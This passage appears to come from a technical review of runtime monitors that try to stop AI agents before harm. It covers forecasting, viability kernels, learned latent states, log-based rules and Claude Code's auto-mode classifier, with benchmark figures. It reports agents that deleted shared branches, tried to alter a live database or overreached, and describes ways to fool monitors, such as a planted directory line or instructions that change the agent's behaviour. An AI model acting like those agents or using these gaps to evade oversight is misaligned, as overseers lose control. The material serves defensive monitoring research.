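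Dhodapkar and Pishori forecast violations over only the next few steps, because a monitor that calculated the chance of staying safe forever would get zero from every state and stop every agent immediately. An agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation in the next step, 24% within two steps and 46% within five.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether an agent will fail its task within a chosen number of steps. Forecasting more steps ahead gave earlier warnings, but on some benchmarks the monitor caught fewer failures, because the early part of a failing run often looks normal.

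In 72 test runs, SafetyDrift's monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

However, SafetyDrift's monitor is given the agent's task type, which alone explains most of this result. Of the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 system-administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at anything the agent did, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). This rule would have separated violating runs from safe ones as well as the forecast did, though the forecast may still help with timing.

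The labels also exaggerate the danger of communication tasks, because they count any external email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent removed that data first.

### Forecasts without hand-written states

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift both need someone to choose the states. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, try to learn them instead. A separate language model reads the run, and TRACES records its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, at each of the agent's actions. A small network compares them with eight recurring patterns it has learned. In one pattern, a tool returns an irrelevant web page and the agent carries on regardless. A second network keeps a running summary and, after each step $t$, estimates

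$$q_t = \Pr(\text{the whole run is unsafe} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t).$$

The training data labels only whole runs as safe or unsafe, which leaves open what score an early step should get. For a safe run, the training pushes every score down. For an unsafe run of $T$ steps, it pushes the score at step $t$ up with weight

$$w_t = \left[\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t/T - \rho}{1 - \rho}\right)\right]^{\gamma},$$

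where $\rho$ sets when the pressure begins and $\gamma$ how sharply it grows. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the first five steps of a ten-step run have no weight, the sixth has 0.2 and the tenth has 1. An additional term favours scores that rise as an unsafe run continues.

Li and colleagues also tried labelling every step of an unsafe run as unsafe. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs, this raised the share of unsafe runs flagged before the last step from 41.4% to 86.9%. But the share of early alerts that were correct fell from 75.9% to 56.6%. About half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, so random alerts would have been correct nearly as often.

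The table gives results for the version that uses Llama 3.1 8B as its reader. ASSEBench, the other benchmark, has 1,476 safety records and 817 security records. The ranking score, which is 50% for guessing, is the chance that an unsafe run scores higher than a safe one, averaged over four points between 20% and 80% of the way through a run.

| | ATBench | ASSEBench safety | ASSEBench security |
|---|---|---|---|
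| Unsafe runs recognised at the end | 91.9% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Unsafe runs flagged before the last step | 41.4% | 39.2% | 62.1% |
| Ranking score during the run | 77.9% | 80.3% | 96.7% |
| Best rival's ranking score | 62.9% | 67.3% | 79.3% |

TRACES ranks unfinished runs much better than competing methods. In one run, an agent collected business contacts, stored personal details, used account credentials, and finally started a payment without asking. TRACES's score rose sharply at the sixth step, before the payment. Yet on two of the three test sets, most unsafe runs set off no alarm until the last step, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

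Some independent evidence supports reading a model's activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of runs that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. Three models trained to detect unsafe content did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe run, but a simple reading of their activations was right up to 94% of the time.

But such a reader may do worse on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. Jiao and Anderson's simplest version scored 93.5 out of 100 on ATBench when its training included other ATBench runs and 59.8 when it did not.

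Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, found a similar problem when they retrained TRACES on SafetyDrift's data. On new runs from that source, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones, with a false-alarm rate of 33.3%. On Agent Security Bench, it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones (21.8% against 16.2%). The rival monitor that Lin and colleagues were presenting also had more false alarms on a different dataset. They set its thresholds using safe runs from SafetyDrift, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% there to 29.4% on AgentDojo.

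An operator could instead ask a general language model when to stop the agent. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models this way on 1,139 runs that were heading for harm. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs before the first sign of risk and only 0.44% too late. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped at the right time and named the right risk in 40.74% of runs. The models often reacted to alarming words rather than to the danger itself, though newer models may do better.

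### What the agent will do and what it could do

A forecast and a viability kernel answer different questions about the same state. Let $\pi$ stand for a way of choosing actions. The kernel is concerned with the best possible choice,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr(\text{the run stays in } K \mid x, \pi),$$

and contains the states where this is certain to succeed. ProbGuard estimates

$$\Pr(\text{the run stays in } K \mid x, \pi_{\text{agent}}),$$

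where $\pi_{\text{agent}}$ is how this particular agent tends to behave.

In the budget example, two agents in the same state can have very different chances of overdrawing the account. At $(10, 4)$, with 10 units left and spending of 4 an hour, an agent needs 6 units to stop, so the state is in the kernel. An agent that cuts its spending with probability 0.9 each hour, and otherwise holds it steady, has a 95% chance of never overdrawing. For an agent that cuts with probability 0.5, the chance is 27%. A forecast monitor with $\theta = 0.9$ would stop only the second agent. A monitor that used the kernel would treat both alike until one of them proposed an action that would take it outside the kernel.

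For this reason, a forecast can justify intervening well before the last recoverable point. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. This label describes how the agent tends to behave. The state is still recoverable in the kernel's sense, because the agent could decide not to send the email.

A forecast can also come too late. Suppose the careful agent at $(10, 4)$ unexpectedly raises its spending and moves to $(5, 5)$, which is outside the kernel. A monitor that scores only the current state gives a 95% chance of avoiding an overdraft before the raise and 0% after it. To prevent the overdraft, the monitor has to score the state that the proposed action would lead to.

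A forecast, unlike a kernel, also depends on which model is running. A forecast learned from an old model may be wrong for a new one that behaves differently. An attacker who plants instructions can also make the forecast wrong by changing the model's behavior during a single run.

Some monitors combine probability with the kernel's question. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that allows action $a$ in state $x$ if

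$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr(\text{safe for } h \text{ steps} \mid x, a, \pi) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk the operator will accept. Such a filter doesn't need to know the agent's habits, only how the environment responds. But each check assumes that the agent will choose as safely as possible from then on. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes, a sequence of bad choices may still lead to harm with high probability.

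Heck and colleagues prove that no filter can always keep the probability of harm within a set limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a harmful one. The operator accepts a 50% chance of harm. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room that is, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to cause harm. The monitor observes only the room the agent is in, so it can't distinguish these agents. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, the last agent exceeds the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

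## Whether an agent's state and its unsafe region can be modelled

Monitors that forecast harm, calculate a kernel, or limit how fast the margin shrinks all need a model of the agent's current state, which states are unsafe, and what each action leads to. The budget agent is easy to model because its state is two numbers, the unsafe set is every negative balance, and subtraction gives the result of each action. Supporters of category rules doubt that anyone can model an agent with a command line and an email account in the same way.

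### What the state would have to contain

*Agentao* (2026), which presents a program for running agents under fixed policies, lists what such an agent can affect, including files, credentials, its stored memory, outside services, tool results and logs. The history of the run matters too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, warns that a check on the current call alone may miss where its data came from.

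A monitor can know some of this exactly, has to estimate some of it, and has no access to the rest:

| Part of the state | Exact | Estimated | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Changes on a machine the monitor controls | How much a lost file matters | Copies on other machines |
| Permissions | Access granted through the monitor's gateway | What a general-purpose command can reach | Other uses of a key the agent has copied |
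| Money committed | Payments from a monitored account | Charges that arrive later | Orders through another account |
| Data disclosed | Files opened and recipients addressed | What a paraphrase reveals | What recipients do with the data |
| Running jobs | Processes on the same machine | Cost and duration of remote jobs | Jobs that outside services start themselves |

The agent's plans also affect what happens next, and a monitor can only infer them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

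In practice, monitors use a summary of the agent's state. Dhodapkar and Pishori, for example, condense 60 combinations of data read, tools used and reversibility into five risk levels.

If a summary of the agent's current state contained everything relevant, adding earlier states would not improve predictions. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, the current risk level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and adding the two previous levels raised this to 83.6%, so the current level leaves out relevant information. The omission did little harm to their monitor, since a version that also used the previous level caught the same share of violations with the same false-alarm rate. ProbGuard also assumes that earlier states add nothing to the prediction, and Wang and Wei call this assumption the main threat to its validity.

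### What existing logs record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs from three benchmarks against rules about the agent's history. A typical rule prohibits deleting anything without earlier approval. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, STAC (attacks assembled from harmless-looking tool calls) and R-Judge (records that people have labelled safe or unsafe).

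The AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge benchmarks do not record real times, a structured description of the state, or whether an action can be undone. Approvals appear in 0 of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals in the log, a rule against unapproved deletion flags every deletion, so a trajectory rule becomes a category rule. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, five such rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

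Kekatos and colleagues also added account history to the rule for bank transfers, so that it flagged only payees who had not appeared in the user's earlier account records. In the banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%. It also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

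The gaps in the logs come largely from the design of the attack benchmarks. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and then lets it work alone, so the user cannot approve anything. In τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks, the agent must ask before it changes a booking or an order, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before such a change.

An attacker can also mislead the monitor by planting text in the log. Kekatos and colleagues added one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account. The payee rule then accepted 94% of the banking runs it had flagged, and a similar rule for email recipients accepted 99%. They fixed this by making the rules trust a name only if it came back from a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and the rules caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the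 directory could still get past the monitor.

### When several states fit the same observations

Pandya and colleagues note that one internal picture of the world can match several real states. Let $I$ be the set of states that fit everything the monitor has observed. To be sure that an action $a$ keeps the agent in a recoverable state, the monitor has to check that

$$f(x, a) \in \mathrm{Viab}(K) \quad \text{for every } x \in I.$$

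Suppose the budget agent's monitor can measure that 20 units are left but not whether spending is 4 or 6 an hour. At a rate of 4, even a raise would leave a margin of 5. At a rate of 6, even a hold would leave a margin of −1. The monitor therefore has to require a cut in both cases, although a raise or a hold would be safe if the rate were 4.

Even this check can be too weak. For example, one of two backups may be corrupt, and restoring it would destroy the customer records. Restoring the other is safe, so both possible states are recoverable. But a monitor without information about which backup is corrupt can't identify the safe one, and has to arrange a test first.

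A kernel that accounts for this must consist of sets of possible states instead of single states. The small version of the budget example had 147 states, which can form about $1.8 \times 10^{44}$ sets. That is too many to enumerate, so designers either measure the missing facts or accept a rougher, more cautious rule.

### Harm one call away

Nagumo's condition tests only the boundary of a safe set. Horváth, Song and Terlaky observe in *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) that Nagumo's theorem does not extend to systems that move in steps. *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011) notes that conditions of this kind are not sufficient for such systems in general.

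Checking only the boundary of a safe set can be enough for a continuous system but miss failures in one that moves in steps. Suppose the safe set is the numbers from 0 to 10, and $x$ changes at the rate $x(10 - x)$. The rate is zero at both ends, so a continuous system that starts inside never leaves. If the system instead adds $x(10 - x)$ in one step, it still stays put at 0 and at 10, so a test of the boundary would reveal no problem, but it jumps from 5 to 30.

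Some systems change both continuously and in sudden jumps. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pendulum that swings freely and then hits a wall. Its safety filter has separate conditions for the swing and the impact. A software agent's state changes almost entirely in jumps, although rented machines keep costing money between calls.

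A fourth action for the budget agent shows how jumps affect the earlier rules. The action reserves a machine for a year at a price of 150 units and leaves the hourly rate unchanged. At $(100, 1)$ the margin is 100, and one reservation would take the balance to −51. The least restrictive filter still works, because it calculates the result before the agent acts. It refuses the reservation at $(100, 1)$ and allows it at $(200, 1)$, where 49 units would remain.

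The filter that slows the approach works less well. If one step may use at most a fifth of the margin, the agent needs a margin of at least 755 to make a purchase that costs 151 in total. Both filters also depend on knowing the price. If the price could be anywhere from 20 to 150 units, the monitor must assume 150.

Distance in the usual sense means little here, since a balance of 100 was one call from disaster. A more useful measure is the smallest number of actions that could take the agent from its current state into the unsafe set, written $N(x)$. A designer can also weight each action by its cost or difficulty and use the cheapest harmful sequence:

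$$D(x) = \min_{\substack{a_1, \dots, a_n \\ \text{leading from } x \text{ into } F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i).$$

With a cost of 1 for every action, $D$ is the same as $N$.

These measures give useful warning when harm takes preparation. To leak a confidential file by email, an agent must read the file, obtain access to email and send the file, so $N = 3$ at the start. Once the agent has done either of the first two, $N = 2$, and a monitor can keep $N$ from falling to 1 by blocking the other.

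But if an agent may delete the customer database, $N = 1$ throughout the run. No state before the deletion gives a reason to intervene, so the least restrictive filter refuses each deletion the agent proposes, as a ban would.

If deleting data is harmful only when no backup exists, a ban on deletion is too broad, and the monitor has to check what the deletion would do. It can look for a backup, or run the command on a copy of the data and inspect what is left. For this, the monitor only needs to model one step accurately, rather than the whole run.

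A scale of danger can mislead people who read it as a distance from a violation. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, an agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, while an agent at the "critical" level, two levels higher, has a 7% chance. This is because mild states occur mostly in communication tasks, where one email completes the violation. Within each type of task, the higher levels are more dangerous.

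How often agents do harm without warning is still unclear. In 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When they fired early, the median lead was one call before the harmful one. The 52.4% may overstate how often there was warning, because the rules react to types of action and may have fired on a harmless earlier step.

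### States learned from inside the model

If people cannot list everything that belongs in the state, a monitor could use the model's own internal representation. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, tried this for offensive text. The method resembles the safety value function from the case for the last recoverable point:

1. The run is one response, and each step adds a token (a word or part of a word). The state $z_t$ is the list of numbers that the model's twentieth layer produces for the latest token. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the likeliest next token, so each response has only one possible continuation.
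2. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability $c$ that the text so far is offensive. The safety score is $\ell = 0.5 - c$, and the unsafe set contains every state with a score of zero or less.
3. The value of a state is the lowest score from that point to the end of the response at step $T$:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{t \le \tau \le T} \ell(z_\tau).$$

4. A small neural network learns $V$ from recorded responses. At the last token, its target is $\ell(z_T)$. At earlier tokens, the target is

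$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

5. In use, the monitor flags a response when $V$ falls to zero or below. A filter can instead try random changes to $z_t$ and keep the one with the highest value.

For example, if the tokens in a four-token response score 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the targets are about −0.186, −0.192, −0.197 and −0.2. The network therefore learns to give the first token a negative value, even though the text is still harmless at that point.

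Karnik and Bansal trained the method on responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts about harmful topics. They tested it on new BeaverTails prompts and on two other sets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. On Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98.5% of offensive responses and passed 75.0% of the others. One competing method flagged almost all responses, and another flagged almost none.

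The table gives averages over the three sets. The third and fourth columns cover only prompts that would otherwise have led to an offensive response.

| Model | Token at first flag | Made inoffensive by the filter | Made inoffensive by the best rival | All responses inoffensive, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 7.8 | 84.8% | 33.4% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 | 73.1% | 48.4% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
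| Ministral 8B | 11.8 | 69.4% | 38.0% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 7.4 | 54.0% | 29.9% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67.4% | 40.4% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

The filter outperformed the alternatives on every model, and nobody had to choose the state's variables by hand. But the last column is lower than it should be. If the filter had repaired 67.4% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses and left all its other responses unchanged, the share of inoffensive responses would have risen to about 99.4%. The filter probably made some harmless responses offensive, but the comparison is rough because the columns come from different training runs.

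Karnik and Bansal also report that the monitor anticipates harm 7 to 10 tokens in advance. The figures they give for this are the positions at which it first flags a response, as in the table, not the number of tokens between the flag and the offensive words. They do give examples in which the flag comes before an insult.

They describe a harmful completion as "inevitable" once $V \le 0$. In viability theory, harm is inevitable if no course of action avoids it. They use the word to mean that the model will produce offensive text if it always picks the likeliest token and nobody intervenes. Many of these responses were avoidable, since the filter diverted more than half of them on every model. A model that picks its tokens partly at random, as deployed models usually do, might also avoid some of them without intervention.

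The unsafe set is also a learned label. A response counts as harmful if a classifier trained on tweets scores it at 0.5 or higher, and the same classifier was used for both training and evaluation. In one example, the filter replaced a passage about sexual violence with a question about how it would feel to be a snowstorm. This counts as a success because the score measures whether a response is offensive, not whether it makes sense. A polite email that discloses a password would also count as safe.

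Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their tests leave out misinformation and other harms, and that their method could use a different classifier. Pandya and colleagues also learn a value function from an internal representation, but they score outcomes such as the bank balance, which is possible because they train in simulated environments. Marín and Chaudhary's proposed monitor avoids modelling the environment by using the agent's behaviour as the state. Designers who use learned states may not have to list the variables themselves, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

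### Harms that nobody listed

The most serious objection to trajectory rules is that people can't list every harm in advance. Let $F^*$ be all the states that people would regret, and $F$ the ones a designer wrote down. A perfect filter for $F$ guarantees nothing about the states in $F^*$ that are missing from $F$, and may even push the agent towards them. Suppose the filter only requires an agent's balance to stay positive. When the money has nearly run out, the agent could cancel the company's backup service to pay for more computing time, and the filter would allow it.

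Kekatos and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a list of risky actions written in advance can miss. They chose five classes, such as deleting, paying and sending, before measuring any results. Of the 483 STAC attacks, 136 ended in an action outside all five, such as editing a spam filter, changing a calendar or adding text to an existing file. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. They missed most of the unsafe records because most of the harm there lay in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private details.

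Those rules covered types of action, so lists of banned actions have the same weakness. A list of permitted actions does better, because it blocks everything else, including actions whose dangers nobody considered. But it doesn't protect against an unforeseen use of a permitted action.

Defenders of trajectory rules reply that a monitor can track a few narrow quantities exactly, such as money spent, disk space used, records changed or people contacted, without modelling everything else. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals of an agent's costs and permissions, and a record of the entities the agent has exposed. Each planned step also includes its estimated cost and whether it can be reversed.

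Limits on such quantities also reduce harms the designer didn't foresee. Limiting an agent to contacting ten people a day, for example, restricts leaks, spam and fraud. The count is reliable if the mail server keeps it, since neither the agent nor anyone who plants text in its inbox can change it.

This reply is convincing for harm that grows with quantity, but not for harm that a single action can cause, such as disclosing a password in one message to an approved colleague. A running total therefore works well for a trajectory rule about spending or bulk changes. To control what a message reveals, a designer has to remove access or rely on a classifier that will sometimes be wrong.

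### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could answer much of this with better logs. Kekatos and colleagues propose that agents' logs record twelve facts about each event, including the time, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. Researchers could then look for pairs of runs in which the same action, taken in the same recorded state, led to different results. The recorded state would be nearly complete if such pairs were rare, but any kernel or forecast based on it would be unreliable if they were common.

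The same logs would show how many calls separated the agent from harm at each point in a run. If most serious incidents took several preparatory steps, a monitor using trajectory rules would have time to intervene. If most needed only one call, bans and checks on individual results would provide nearly all the protection.

Testing the unsafe set requires a different experiment. Designers would write down their definition of harm before deployment. Later, people who had not seen the definition would collect the incidents that users complained about. The share of these incidents that the definition covered would measure how much harm people can foresee. Researchers should report this share separately for money, data, files and written content, since a definition that covers nearly every overspend may still miss most harmful messages.

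## What false alarms cost

A monitor that works from incomplete logs or uncertain forecasts will sometimes stop an agent that would have done no harm. Its designer has to decide how many of these false alarms to accept to prevent one harmful action.

### How likely harm must be

Suppose a needless intervention costs $c$, and an intervention that prevents harm saves $L$. If the probability of harm is $p$, intervening gains $pL$ on average and loses $(1-p)c$. It is worthwhile when

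$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If needlessly blocking one of the budget agent's purchases costs 1 unit and an overdraft costs 500, the threshold for blocking is an overdraft probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%. At that threshold, the monitor breaks even with 500 false alarms for every overdraft it prevents.

ProbGuard's threshold $\theta$ is a probability of staying safe, so the matching value is $L/(c+L)$, here 99.8%. A threshold of 0.9 would be right only if the harm were nine times as bad as a false alarm. The 0.3 threshold, which gave no false alarms in the driving tests, would be right only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as the harm.

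Few forecasts are precise enough for a threshold of 0.2%. Even if an agent completed 1,500 runs without harm, an operator could be only 95% confident that the risk per run was below 0.2%.

The formula also compares intervening now with never intervening, but a monitor can often wait and intervene later. Suppose the budget agent at $(20, 5)$ is about to hold its spending, and has a 90% chance of overdrawing the account if the monitor never intervenes. The hold leads to $(15, 5)$, where the monitor could still force it to cut. So $p$ should include only the harm that later checks would fail to prevent. If later checks always work, $p$ is zero and the monitor should wait, as under the second rule. But if the monitor has a 1% chance of missing its last opportunity, $p$ is 0.9%, which is above the threshold, so it should intervene now, and this is the reason for intervening early under the third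 rule.

### When the intervention does damage

An agent may ignore a warning, or the warning may lead it to abandon a correct approach. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail its task. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the monitor either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. The monitor could intervene up to three times in a run.

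The table shows the share of tasks completed on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer. The last two columns are upper limits, one for a monitor that intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail and one for letting the agent finish twice and picking the better result.

| Agent | No monitor | Best monitored version | Perfect prediction | Better of two finished runs |
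|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The monitor helped no agent and badly hurt one. All the harm on HotPotQA came from interrupting agents that had the right answer within their first two steps. One agent, asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, correctly answered "Gweilo" at once, but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong. MiniMax often ran out of steps, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

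Most of the damage to Qwen's accuracy came from interrupting it at all, so better timing would not have solved the problem. Qwen answered 51% of questions correctly with the critic at its usual setting, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps.

Let $r$ be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and $d$ the share of sound runs that it derails. The success rate changes by $pr - (1-p)d$, so intervening helps only if

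$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates in a small pilot before switching on a monitor. They ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a household simulation in which Qwen failed 89% of the time. The monitor rescued about 12% of failing runs and derailed about 56% of those that would have succeeded, so it should help only when the failure rate is above 82%. Qwen's failure rate met that condition, and over the full 202 tasks the best version of the monitor raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The 56% is a rough estimate, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded on each pass.

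Some of the paper's other figures conflict. For GLM-4.7, the combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA, a test of general assistants, are 58 rescued runs and 13 derailed ones. These counts imply more successes with the monitor, but the measured success rates, which are more direct evidence, stayed level or fell on both tests.

These experiments treat a derailed task as being as bad as a failed one. If harm costs $L$ and a derailed run costs $c$, the condition becomes

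$$p > \frac{dc}{dc + rL}.$$

With the ALFWorld rates, the threshold falls from 82% to 0.9% if the harm is 500 times as bad as a derailed run. An intervention that doesn't help the agent complete more tasks can therefore still be worth using to prevent serious harm. Picking the better of two finished runs doesn't prevent that harm, because the first run may already have deleted the data.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) also questions prediction accuracy as a measure of a monitor's value, because a predictor can score well just by recognising difficult tasks. It recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. Many false alarms are acceptable if each one wastes little work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens overall,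 although it also restarts 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these requests, and many had stopped paying close attention (*approval fatigue*). Users could switch off all the requests, but that was dangerous. Anthropic's incident log includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, and one that tried to alter a live database.

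In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended it to every plan. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read, and commands that the user's own narrow rules allow, run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because a version-control system usually lets people inspect and undo them.
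3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of helper agents.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and is told to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If it flags an action, it receives the same material again in the second stage, with instructions to reason before deciding.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check facts that appear only in those results. If an agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

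The March version had more than twenty block rules, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The list has since grown. Most of the rules don't apply if the user has specifically asked for the action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared code history, but "force-push this branch" does. Other rules, called *hard denies*, apply whatever the user has asked for. The built-in hard deny covers sending private data to outside destinations. An organisation can also write fixed bans that apply before the classifier runs.

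When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. In March, reaching either limit ended a session if no user was present. According to the current *Permission modes* documentation, such a session now continues without running the blocked action.

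Auto mode is partly a category rule and partly a trajectory rule. Its block rules list types of action, but whether it blocks an action also depends on what the user has said and what the agent has done. It does not predict the rest of the run.

### Rare dangers and many alarms

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees to count false alarms. It also tested it on 52 "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

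| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Because the sample contained only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

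A false-alarm rate of 0.4% looks negligible, but most actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Both stages together would catch it with a probability of 83%, and would also block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless actions. The share of alarms that are true is then

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 40} \approx 2\%.$$

If one action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Operators can't tell from the error rates how far to trust an alarm unless they know how common dangerous actions are.

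An alarm that is wrong 98% of the time can still be worth acting on. With $c = 1$ and $L = 500$, the threshold for acting was a 0.2% chance that the alarm is true, and this alarm's 2% chance is ten times that. Alarms from the first stage alone would be true only 0.11% of the time, which is below the threshold.

False alarms also add up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions is

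$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

If every block ended the run, false alarms would stop more than half of such sessions. Anthropic instead lets the agent continue after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

False alarms probably cluster. The classifier treats any server it hasn't been told about as external, so it may repeatedly block the same routine upload in one project and block nothing in another. If false alarms cluster, fewer sessions have one than if they were independent, but those sessions have more of them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto had a block, whether correct or mistaken. Independent false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions with about 26 checked actions.

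The threshold can also show whether the second stage was worth adding. It spares 8.1% of harmless actions and misses an additional 10.4% of dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that is a good trade as long as

$$\frac{L}{c} < \frac{0.9999 \times 0.081}{0.0001 \times 0.104} \approx 7{,}800.$$

If a retry takes ten seconds, 7,800 retries take about 22 hours of an agent's time. Losing a live database is worse, so if lost time were the only harm from false alarms, using the strict first stage alone would seem better. But the harm isn't proportional to the number of false alarms. In a session of 200 checked actions, the first stage alone would average 17 false blocks, close to the 20 at which auto mode returns to asking the user. Users may also switch off a monitor that annoys them. If the first stage alone drove away just 12% of its users, it would stop fewer dangerous actions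 in total than the two stages do.

### What happens when people are asked

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A user who rejects a plan may only want to change it, but the difference suggests that people read approval requests when they are rare and substantial.

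Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

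The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%. Asking people to approve everything the classifier passes would therefore have prevented little.

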